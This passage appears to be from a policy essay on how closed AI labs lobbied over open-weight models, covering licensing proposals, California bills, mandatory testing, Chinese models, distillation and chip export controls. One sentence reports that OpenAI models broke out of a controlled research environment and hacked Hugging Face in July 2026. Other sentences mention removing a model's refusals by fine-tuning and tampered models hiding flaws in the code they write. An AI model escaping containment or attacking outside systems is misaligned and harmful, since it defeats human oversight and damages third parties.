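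A host can also correct its mistakes after release. Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI safety taskforce, said that a closed system gave governments something closer to an off switch. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records a member of the House of Lords putting this remark to Meta and Microsoft in November 2023. The committee's chair then asked whether anyone could withdraw an unsafe model. Rob Sherman of Meta said it depended on the technology and its use, and talked about precautions before release, guidance for deployers and licence terms. None of these would retrieve a copy from someone determined to misuse it.

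This defence has limits. The host's score of 15 holds only until someone steals the weights, because the thief would have the version that scores 600. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint from May 2023, warned that people with access to weights could easily move them between countries. Real criminals may also be more persistent than examiners. If a model's marginal risk is slight, blocking its publication would prevent few attacks and deny the model to everyone with a legitimate use for it.

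The unequal burden is therefore easiest to justify for models that would add a serious new danger. For ordinary models, it would weigh heavily on publishers without making anyone much safer. The merits of the labs' proposals depend on where they put the threshold and whether they set a limit or prescribe safeguards that only a model's host can provide.

### Altman's licence and OpenAI's carve-out

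Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a threshold of capability, along with testing before release. In his spoken testimony, he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" (The Washington Times, 2023). Under registration, the government might only learn that a model exists, without the power to refuse it that licensing provides.

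When senators questioned him, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Revoking a licence would stop a host from selling access but have little effect on weights people had already downloaded. Altman also said new laws should not stop small companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale. According to GeekWire (2023), he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train and deploy large language models, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

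OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, turned that remark into an explicit exemption six days later. It proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit their deployment and set security requirements. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

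The threshold was meant to be very high. The paper was about systems more powerful than any technology yet created, and it described the risks of existing models as similar to those of other internet technologies. The exemption would have covered every open model of 2023 and OpenAI's own GPT-4, so it both supported openness and benefited OpenAI.

Above the threshold, an open developer would have been much worse off than a host. The authority's power to limit deployment could have ruled out publishing weights, and no developer can keep weights secure after publishing them. OpenAI did not say whether an open project could ever qualify.

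OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. This would have been a strange choice for a company trying to protect its lead, because the cap would have slowed OpenAI first and given the companies behind it, including publishers of open weights, time to catch up.

### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Microsoft endorsed Altman's call about a week after the hearing and supplied much of the missing detail. It proposed different rules for three layers of the industry. Existing laws would govern applications, such as a bank's lending software. The most powerful models and the data centres that ran them would need licences.

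To get a licence for a "highly capable" model, a developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous abilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test it. Monitoring would have to continue after release so that models stayed "under human control at all times". In Microsoft's diagram of the scheme, models could be deployed only for approved uses "in a licensed AI data center".

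This last condition requires hosting, so in effect it directly restricted open weights, as did the narrower licence for weapons-related models that Microsoft described to NTIA in 2024. The publisher whose improved model scored 20 even after fine-tuning could pass all of Microsoft's tests and still be unable to publish the model.

As a cloud host, Microsoft stood to gain from such a law, but it tried to limit this advantage. Developers could build or operate their own infrastructure if they met the standards, as could operators of power grids and other critical systems. A large hospital could conceivably have qualified too, but a hobbyist or small research group probably could not.

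The scheme would also have burdened Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would have had to secure its data centres to an official standard, share information about threats with the regulator and, for sensitive uses, check customers' identities as banks do. These measures would have been expensive, though a company that already ran a large cloud service could more easily afford them than a newcomer.

The threshold again exempted most open developers. Microsoft said it wanted to regulate only the few models that were redefining the frontier, not "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". It preferred to define those few by their capabilities, but would accept a compute threshold until there was a way to do that. It also offered governments its specialised knowledge to help them set the threshold.

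### Two more proposals from July 2023

The clearest statement about open models came from a research paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023). Its many authors included academics, policy institute staff, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were building, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. It treated open release, along with theft and imitation, as a way dangerous capabilities could spread beyond anyone's control. It called the open release of less capable models a public good but urged great restraint with frontier models.

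The paper noted that not all of its authors endorsed every claim and that they did not speak for their employers. It is good evidence of the ideas circulating among the labs' policy staff in 2023 but weak evidence of what the companies were asking for.

Later that month, Amodei gave Anthropic's view to the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman. He asked for tighter security across the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the servers that store models, and for more money for the government's work on measuring AI systems. He also wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests before public release, some run by outside bodies and national security experts. He estimated that within two or three years AI might supply the steps that most people lacked to carry out a large biological attack.

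Amodei's testing proposal required models to meet a standard but did not require developers to host them, so the improved published model could in principle have passed. When senators raised open models, he supported releasing small ones but thought that continuing to release ever larger ones could become very dangerous, because developers could not monitor or control them after release. Anthropic published no models itself, so his concern about open releases did not affect its own products, although the tests would have delayed them.

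### What the labs told the House of Lords

Microsoft and Meta were able to debate licensing in person at a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing on 14 November 2023, part of the committee's inquiry into large language models. Owen Larter of Microsoft again asked for a licensing regime for frontier models and for the operators of the supercomputers that ran them. He said open-source models had a role and that Microsoft released some itself, but he wanted great care over publishing the next generation of models, which might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

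Sherman questioned the licence more than the testing. He said that large companies such as Microsoft and Meta could cope with advance approval, but that the overhead would be too much for smaller ones and would limit competition. He preferred requiring developers to assess their models against agreed standards before release and keep a record that a regulator could inspect later. Baroness Harding compared this to company accounts, which have to meet a clear standard although the government doesn't approve each set, and Sherman agreed.

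His alternative would have saved the publisher in the example from waiting for an official decision, but the model would still have had to meet the limit. If the agreed standard allowed 50 successes, a model that scored 600 after fine-tuning would fail. Sherman accepted that the right response to some risks might be "not releasing or releasing in a more limited way". The two companies were therefore closer on open models than their argument over licences suggested. They disagreed mainly about who should decide and how much the process should cost.

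Google DeepMind did not ask for licences. A week later, Zoubin Ghahramani, one of its vice-presidents, told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that Google had good reasons to be cautious about which models it opened. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that he favoured regulation by sector, so that people who understood transport would regulate self-driving cars.

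Ghahramani also argued that "systems are not models". Someone who knew all of a model's hundreds of billions of weights would still not know how the finished product affected its users, because that depended on the guard rails around it. This is a reasonable point about transparency. If lawmakers applied it to safety tests, examiners would measure complete products, and the host in the example would score 15 instead of 600. On copyright, he worried that writers and artists would be harder to protect if all models had open weights, because people could do whatever they wanted with a released model.

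Jonas Andrulis, the head of the German developer Aleph Alpha, made the opposite complaint in the same session. He said European rules required documentation of training data but let developers keep crucial functions behind an API, where customers could neither inspect them nor run them on their own premises. A law requiring that customers be able to do both would apply to every developer, but those that publish their weights would comply easily, while those that only host their models would struggle. A neutral rule can therefore burden either group, depending on what legislators require.

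OpenAI was due to appear with Google DeepMind but sent nobody, since its board had dismissed Altman four days earlier. OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated 5 December 2023, asked for investment in the science of measuring dangerous capabilities and for independent experts to test systems before deployment. It said better tests would help officials decide which systems should have "heightened safety obligations". It mentioned neither licences nor open models, although it was answering a direct question about what regulation should look like. OpenAI therefore did not use every opportunity to press for a licence, though it may have thought its earlier proposals were well known.

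### The finding on regulatory capture

The House of Lords committee's final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), said Microsoft and Google generally supported open models but believed powerful ones needed more guardrails. It then reported "mounting concern about regulatory capture" and concluded that the risk was "real and growing".

The committee described two ways regulatory capture could happen. Companies could lobby for rules that kept out competitors, or officials who lacked technical knowledge could come to rely on a small group of industry experts. The second can happen without bad intentions. Microsoft's offer to help governments define a licensing threshold fits it well, because officials needed the information and Microsoft would have been helping to decide which of its competitors needed a licence.

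Several witnesses put the danger more strongly. Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting large AI businesses set up a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative risks. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that dominant companies would use their wealth to influence regulators. The House of Lords relied largely on such warnings and on general trends, such as staff exchanges and reports that technology companies were funding the salaries of congressional staff. It did not find that any lab had captured a regulator or identify any proposal on open models as an attempt to do so.

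The committee wanted the government to change its procedures by measuring how new standards would affect competition, having people systematically challenge policies before adopting them, and publishing proposed technical standards for consultation. In the example, this would have made the choice among the four measures public. The committee also recommended that ministers make competition an explicit goal and avoid stifling "low-risk open access model providers". It thus accepted the closed labs' distinction between ordinary and dangerous models, but did not accept that the labs should decide which models were dangerous.

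Tina Stowell, who chaired the committee, later urged ministers in a debate to avoid policies that "limit open source AI development", according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. Computer Weekly also reported that she complained about the government's reply to the report, saying it had done too little to protect competition and guard against capture.

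### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made many of these ideas law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. No open model had used that much computation. Meta's largest, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Developers of covered models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test for catastrophic risks and take reasonable care to prevent them.

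Two clauses especially affected publishers of open weights. One required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which is impossible once its weights are published. Wiener amended it in June 2024 to cover only copies under the developer's control. The other clause kept the original developer responsible for modified versions unless the person modifying the model spent more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so a publisher would still have been responsible for copies that other people had deliberately made dangerous.

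Meta objected on these grounds. Sherman wrote to Wiener that the bill would endanger the open-source models on which start-ups and small businesses relied. The closed labs' main requests were about other things:

- **OpenAI** opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate the safety of frontier models. He argued that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.
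- **Google** opposed it as well.
- **Anthropic** offered in July to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted to drop a planned state agency and limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Developers would instead be liable after a catastrophe, and courts would consider how good their safety plans had been. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

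Anthropic's amendments would have eased the burden on developers that had to file, including most of the burden on open developers. Liability after the fact could still have been harder on open developers, because a court might ask what a developer had done once it noticed misuse. A developer that hosted its model could point to accounts it had closed, while one that had published its weights would have few such steps to cite.

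The bill helps test the accusation against the labs. Its duties would have been harder for Meta, the leading open developer, to meet than for its closed rivals, so a company that cared mainly about handicapping open models had reason to support it. OpenAI and Google opposed it, which suggests that they cared more about avoiding duties of their own. Anthropic's eventual support could reflect either a sincere fear of catastrophe or a wish for rules that suited it, but its amendments made the bill less demanding for all developers.

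Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected partly to the threshold, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large, expensive ones the bill covered.

### SB 53 and a lighter approach

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, two years after asking for licences, he instead stressed that ill-considered rules must not leave American AI "slowed down", Fortune (2025) reported. In a later policy statement, OpenAI said that most developers, open-source models and uses of existing technology should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and should not have to deal with different rules in fifty states. This would have limited the burden on both open developers and OpenAI's own current products.

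California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not require developers to get permission before release, and it sets no limit on danger like the one in the example. A company that publishes weights can comply without changing how it releases them.

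Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, the only one of the three labs to do so. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or agreed to safety testing with the federal government. In principle, any developer could have qualified, whether or not it published its weights. OpenAI had already committed itself to the European Code, but Meta had refused to sign it and would have needed the federal route.

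### Mandatory testing in 2026

By September 2026 OpenAI was again asking Congress for compulsory rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, called for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting for the most capable models. He also listed SB 53 among the state laws OpenAI had supported and endorsed four more California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to back.

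Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities, and the timing supports this. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had rated its unreleased Astra model a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). These events also gave OpenAI reason to repair its reputation and to influence a law that now looked more likely. However, its own systems had caused the alarm, and its proposals dealt mainly with laboratories like itself.

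The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers working far below it. Lehane said that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He said that open models were useful for cybersecurity and for customers who needed to keep their data at home, and that most open models competed on cost and control instead of capability.

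The same article predicted that open models would approach the current frontier, which makes the exemption less certain. If Congress fixed the threshold at today's level of capability, the best open models would soon cross it. If the threshold rose with the frontier, they might stay exempt, but so would models with abilities that had seemed dangerous enough to regulate a year earlier. OpenAI asked for rules that were both "capability-based" and limited to a handful of labs, which will be possible only while few companies can build models above the threshold.

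OpenAI also wanted to require developers to monitor their models for behaviour that defied human intentions. A developer that published its model's weights could do this during training, testing and its own use of the model, which covered most of OpenAI's examples, but could not do it when others ran the model on their own computers. The effect on open developers would depend on two questions that Lehane's article did not settle: whether Congress would extend the duty beyond release, and whether the common tests would measure a model with or without its hosted safeguards.

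AB 1864, one of the four state bills, would make open models safer without putting any duty on their developers. It requires makers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards. If a would-be attacker cannot order the material, a model's advice is less useful, whether the model is hosted or downloaded. OpenAI had recommended such screening to NTIA two years earlier, when it proposed that developers of the most expensive models assess them for catastrophic risk.

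In July 2026, Anthropic supported mandatory testing on similar terms. It backed tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and approved of industry proposals to exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities. The following month, Amodei wrote that the company tried to design rules that slowed frontier developers and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Amodei also pointed out, as Kahn reported, that many of the measures Anthropic favoured exempted companies whose revenue or training spending fell below a certain level, or applied only to the most advanced models.

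A university's small model would qualify for any of these three exemptions. A start-up that built a dangerous model cheaply would be exempt under a test of revenue or spending, but not under a test of capability. Meta's strongest open model would probably not qualify for any of them. The exemptions are therefore a much better answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small open developers than to the charge that it wants to restrain its largest open competitor.

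David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, rejected the whole approach. He accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture and said an AI agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Kahn replied that restaurants and carmakers still compete despite safety rules, but conceded that large companies usually find compliance easier. Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable even if the exemptions work. A delay of several months would hurt every covered developer, but a closed lab could keep selling the models it had already released, while a young company waiting to publish its first frontier model might have no other income.

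## Requests to act against Chinese models, distillation and chip sales

Licences and safety tests would apply to a model wherever its developer was based. From early 2025 the closed labs also asked the US government to act against developers in China, where several leading companies publish their weights. Of the labs' requests, these come closest to asking for limits on particular open competitors.

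The requests followed the January 2025 release of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone could download. The next month, the White House invited proposals for its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all replied in March.

### OpenAI's line about Chinese models

OpenAI's submission, signed by Lehane (2025), proposes changes to the "diffusion rule", an export control that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could import advanced American AI chips. Fewer than 20 countries were in Tier I, which had no cap on imports, according to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). OpenAI wanted to admit many more countries to Tier I if they committed to democratic principles for AI, and to keep China in Tier III.

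OpenAI suggested security requirements that "could" apply to data centres in Tier I countries. One was "Banning the use of PRC [People's Republic of China]-produced equipment ..." that "violate user privacy" and "create security risks such as the risk of IP ...".

Meyer reported this as a proposal for a global ban on Chinese models. Elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI asked for "global bans" on Chinese-aligned AI infrastructure such as Huawei's chips, but it did not mention models there. The ban on models would have applied to anyone who used a data centre in an allied country. A German company that rented servers to run R1 would have had to stop, while a student with a small DeepSeek model on a laptop could have carried on. DeepSeek would still have lost many potential users, since few organisations own the hardware for a large model.

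It is also uncertain which models OpenAI meant. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, could not tell whether the word covered DeepSeek's API, its open models or both. The answer matters because OpenAI's reasons apply to them differently:

- **Privacy.** OpenAI said that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over user data. This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app or API. A company that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers sends DeepSeek nothing.
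- **Manipulation.** OpenAI feared that the Chinese Communist Party might compel DeepSeek to alter its models to cause harm, and warned against building on them in critical infrastructure. This could apply to downloaded weights too. A tampered model might, for example, leave hidden flaws in the software it writes.
- **Illicit use.** OpenAI said that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain crimes such as identity fraud, which would be true however people reached them.

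Openness was not the stated reason for the ban, but OpenAI did complain that DeepSeek was "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and claimed that users gave up their privacy and security in exchange. In making this argument, OpenAI treated a free app and a free download as the same thing.

In the same submission, OpenAI supported American open models. It called the choice between open and closed models a false one, saying "we need both", and argued that making open models readily available to developers abroad would strengthen the American position. It also said that any controls on weights should favour American models over Chinese ones. OpenAI had no recent open-weight language model at the time, and released gpt-oss five months later.

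The suggestion would directly restrict some open-weight models based on where they come from. It is short and tentative, and the fifteen-page document it appears in is mostly about state laws, copyright, energy and government purchasing.

### What the other three asked for

Anthropic (2025) also discussed DeepSeek's R1 but did not ask for a ban. In its tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic added that R1 did not yet have capabilities that directly threatened national security, so its answers would probably not have been very useful for making a weapon. Anthropic asked the government to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic.

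Anthropic recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" to keep advanced models from adversaries, but did not say which weights it meant. Anyone in the world can download a published model, so restricting the export of published weights would amount to banning their release. However, US export rules generally exempt published material, and Anthropic did not ask to change that. It may have meant only secret weights that a company moves to a foreign data centre or that a thief steals. Its security proposals contained nothing in favour of American open models. In July 2026 Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

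Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentioned neither DeepSeek nor open-weight models. A year earlier, Google had told NTIA that there should be a strong presumption against publishing the weights of dangerous future models. It did not repeat this to an administration friendlier to open models. The closest it came was requesting research into safeguards such as "tamper-proofing", which would make it harder to remove a published model's protections.

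Microsoft's submission dealt with electricity, public data, skills and fraud, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Neither summary includes a request about Chinese models. In May Microsoft's president told the Senate that the AI economy needed both "open source and proprietary developers". In his testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), he listed DeepSeek among the companies whose models other businesses build on, and he gave no warning about it. Microsoft hosts many companies' models, so it had less reason than OpenAI to want DeepSeek's models removed.

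Meta worried that the government might restrict Meta's own releases. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes the company's argument that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta would have been among the main beneficiaries of a ban on Chinese models, because companies that could no longer run R1 but still wanted a model of their own might have turned to Llama.

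### How distillation works

"IP theft" in OpenAI's submission probably referred at least partly to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Developers now often use it to produce training data for language models.

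Suppose a lab wants its model to write better code. It asks the teacher to solve 100,000 programming problems and write out its reasoning for each. The lab runs the solutions, throws away the 30,000 that fail, and trains the student to reproduce the other 70,000. It gets these worked examples without paying programmers to write them.

In another method, the student writes several answers to each problem, the teacher grades them against a list of criteria, and further training makes the student more likely to give answers like the best ones. The student can improve this way without copying any of the teacher's text.

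Neither method reveals the teacher's weights. Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, told senators that distillation could speed up or replace some stages of training but could not be used to steal a whole model. Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models in their research. The labs object when competitors distil their models, because their terms of service forbid customers to use the outputs to build rival products. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over when distillation is theft and when it is standard industry practice.

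OpenAI warned of IP theft in the same submission in which it argued that training on copyrighted works without permission was fair use, because its models learn patterns instead of reproducing the works. A Chinese lab could make much the same argument about learning from ChatGPT. The best reply is that ChatGPT's customers agree to terms that forbid this, and that the accused labs allegedly hid who they were.

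A company can distil a rival's model and keep the result secret, so distillation doesn't explain why the accused Chinese labs publish their weights. But both practices suit a company that is behind the leaders and short of chips. Distillation helps it catch up with less computing power. Publishing the weights lets it win users it could not serve itself, because they run the model on their own hardware. It also reassures foreign customers who would not send their data to China. American companies including Airbnb have used Chinese open models for customer support and internal software work, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

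### The complaints of 2026

In a memo to the House select committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to a Reuters report in The News. DeepSeek employees allegedly used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and relied on unauthorised resellers, according to a summary of the evidence by FDD, a national security think tank. The summary does not include the number of accounts or exchanges. OpenAI also argued that safeguards often disappear when someone copies a model's capabilities, which makes misuse in biology and chemistry easier, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

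Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its main model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

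| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it was allegedly trying to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, handling politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

DeepSeek, the company that most alarmed Washington, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

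These figures come only from the accusers. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations, but it did not publish the underlying logs, and its post includes no response from the companies. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately answer questions about OpenAI's memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. The accusation has some support beyond the two labs. The House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have distilled OpenAI's models unlawfully, as Mahmood (2026) told the same committee, and Google had reported attempts to distill its own models.

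It is harder to say how much distillation has helped. At an average of 1,000 words each, the 16 million answers would have come to 16 billion words, less than 1% of the several trillion that leading models train on. But the answers dealt mostly with coding and reasoning, where good examples are scarce, so they might have helped far more than their volume suggests.

In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation. He also said that each week Anthropic was closing millions of accounts that helped with distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The February figure was 24,000 accounts, but it covered only three campaigns.

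Toner accepted that Chinese labs were distilling American models, but doubted that this was the main reason they kept up. She thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including Chinese innovation and the theft of secrets by hackers and employees. Her view is safer to rely on, because she has no model to sell and Chhabra did not explain how he arrived at his estimate.

### Remedies for distillation

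Anthropic asked for a "coordinated response" from AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers. It was already sharing signs of distillation with other labs and the authorities, and had tightened identity checks on the educational, security research and start-up accounts that distillers most often exploited. In July it said the government should "crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" and deter them through policy, but it proposed no particular law. It said a blanket ban on open-weight models was the wrong remedy. Microsoft published a text calling for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions on techniques useful for innovation.

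The effect on open-weight developers would depend on what such a law prohibited. A law against fraudulent accounts would not burden an honest developer. A law against training a competing model on another company's outputs would apply to everyone, but would most burden developers without a strong model of their own. For example, a French start-up would break the law if it paid for Claude, asked it to explain 50,000 medical questions and trained a small open model on the explanations. Google could still distil its own Gemini models into smaller ones. Open developers would have to rely on models whose licences allow training on their outputs, and many of the best of those are Chinese.

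Anthropic has not asked for a law that broad, and it complained about secret, large-scale campaigns. Toner warned that even narrower measures could backfire. A company that blocks suspicious patterns of use will also block some legitimate customers, and a company that focuses on distillation may neglect the theft of its weights, which would be much more damaging. She preferred measures such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, which also help against other threats.

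### How chip limits reach published weights

Export controls on chips can affect open models even if they don't mention weights, because developers need chips to train a model before they can publish it. Anthropic pressed for these controls harder than the other labs. In March 2025 it asked the government to restrict Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The H20 was weaker than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Training a reasoning model requires generating a lot of text, because the model writes many attempts at each problem and learns from the successful ones.

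Anthropic also wanted tighter rules for countries in the middle tier. It asked for agreements against smuggling before a high-risk country could host a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. The diffusion rule let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit. It repeated its case for stronger controls to the Commerce Department in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025).

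Lowering that limit could have delayed open developers with no connection to China. For example, a research group in a middle-tier country might want to train and publish a model using 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,700 of them would finish the training in about five months. Halving the limit would extend that to ten months unless the group got a licence for more chips. A closed developer in the same country would face the same delay.

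Anthropic argued that distillation partly defeats the chip controls by letting Chinese labs build better models than their hardware would otherwise allow. It added that the controls were still worth having because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) gave another reason why the controls had not stopped DeepSeek. He said the company had probably obtained the H800 chips used for R1 before controls on them took effect in October 2023.

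These explanations are plausible, but together they make the policy hard to refute, because its supporters can credit the controls if Chinese labs fall behind and blame distillation or old stocks of chips if they catch up. Chhabra's estimate allows a partial test. If American labs stopped most distillation and their lead stayed at six to nine months, the case for blaming distillation would look weak.

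A Chinese lab can also avoid import controls by renting chips in another country. It sends its training data to a data centre there, trains its model and downloads the weights. In March 2025 Microsoft asked for more resources to enforce the part of the diffusion rule that confined the most advanced exported chips to data centres certified by the US government. Meyer reported that Microsoft wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting from small operators in Asia and the Middle East that asked few questions. Microsoft competes with those operators for customers and could expect to qualify for certification more easily than they could.

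Google took the opposite view of the rule. It supported the security aims but complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". OpenAI wanted no caps for Tier I countries, where it hoped American AI would spread, and tighter controls on China. All four companies agreed on denying chips to China. They disagreed about how much the controls should inconvenience everyone else, and their positions on this mostly matched what each of them sold.

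### What the government did

The Trump administration did not adopt OpenAI's suggested ban. Its July 2025 Action Plan encouraged open models and also called for evaluations of foreign ones, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Anthropic had asked for similar testing. It welcomed much of the plan but said that strict export controls were still a crucial next step.

The administration did not consistently follow any of the labs on chips. It rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025, which suited Google more than Anthropic. It had required licences for H20 sales to China in April, as Anthropic had wanted, but it let sales resume that summer.

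The government responded to the distillation complaints in April 2026 with a memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accusing foreign actors, and China in particular, of industrial-scale distillation. He warned that these actors could release products that seemed to match American models on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. OpenAI and Anthropic executives also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China.

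Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to significant computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule closes much of the gap that Microsoft had described twenty months earlier. It also resembles the action against smuggling and "workarounds" that Anthropic called for in July. Neither company necessarily caused the rule, since officials had their own reasons to want the gap closed.

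The rule covers Chinese companies whether or not they publish their models, but its effect on open weights could be large. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Developers worldwide who build on Moonshot's Kimi models would wait longer for the next version, though the models they have already downloaded would keep working.

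Congress was still considering further measures in early December. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that lawmakers might add tougher chip controls to the annual defence bill. Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This bill would still let people use Chinese models, and it would help American companies that publish weights more than those that don't.

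### China as a state rival and as a source of cheap models

The requests on chips fit a concern about the Chinese state better than a plan to suppress open weights. Anthropic said its greatest fear was an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. A shortage of chips would make such a model harder to train, while a ban on open-weight models would have no effect on it. Chip controls also don't affect American and European publishers of open weights, except those that might find chips harder to buy.

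The distillation complaints are more mixed. Anthropic argued that open release multiplies the danger of a distilled model, because its capabilities then spread beyond any government's control. By July it was describing the open weights as "far less relevant" than the Chinese state's backing. The labs have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, because a competitor can copy a skill they spent heavily to develop and then undercut them. It can do this whether it sells access or publishes weights, though publishing weights pushes their prices down further.

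OpenAI's proposed ban on Chinese models is the hardest request to explain by security alone. It would have done little to slow Chinese research or the Chinese army, but it would immediately have stopped customers in allied countries from running a free alternative to OpenAI's products in a data centre. Requiring Chinese models to run only on servers outside China's reach would have dealt with the privacy problem, and testing for hidden flaws would have addressed part of the danger of manipulation. OpenAI did propose that the government test foreign models for back doors, but it proposed the ban as well.

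Even so, OpenAI wanted American open models to spread, and by August 2025 it was releasing some itself. Google had the same commercial reason to want R1 out of allied data centres but didn't ask for such a restriction. The record therefore shows that one lab suggested restricting Chinese competitors, some of them open, but not that the closed labs used China as a pretext to attack open models in general.

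Chinese companies are now the main suppliers of strong open-weight models. If chip limits delay the successors to Kimi K3 and American publishers don't fill the gap, businesses that want to run a capable model on their own servers will have fewer to choose from, and the closed labs will face less pressure to keep their prices low, whether or not they intended this.

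## What lobbying registers and meeting records show

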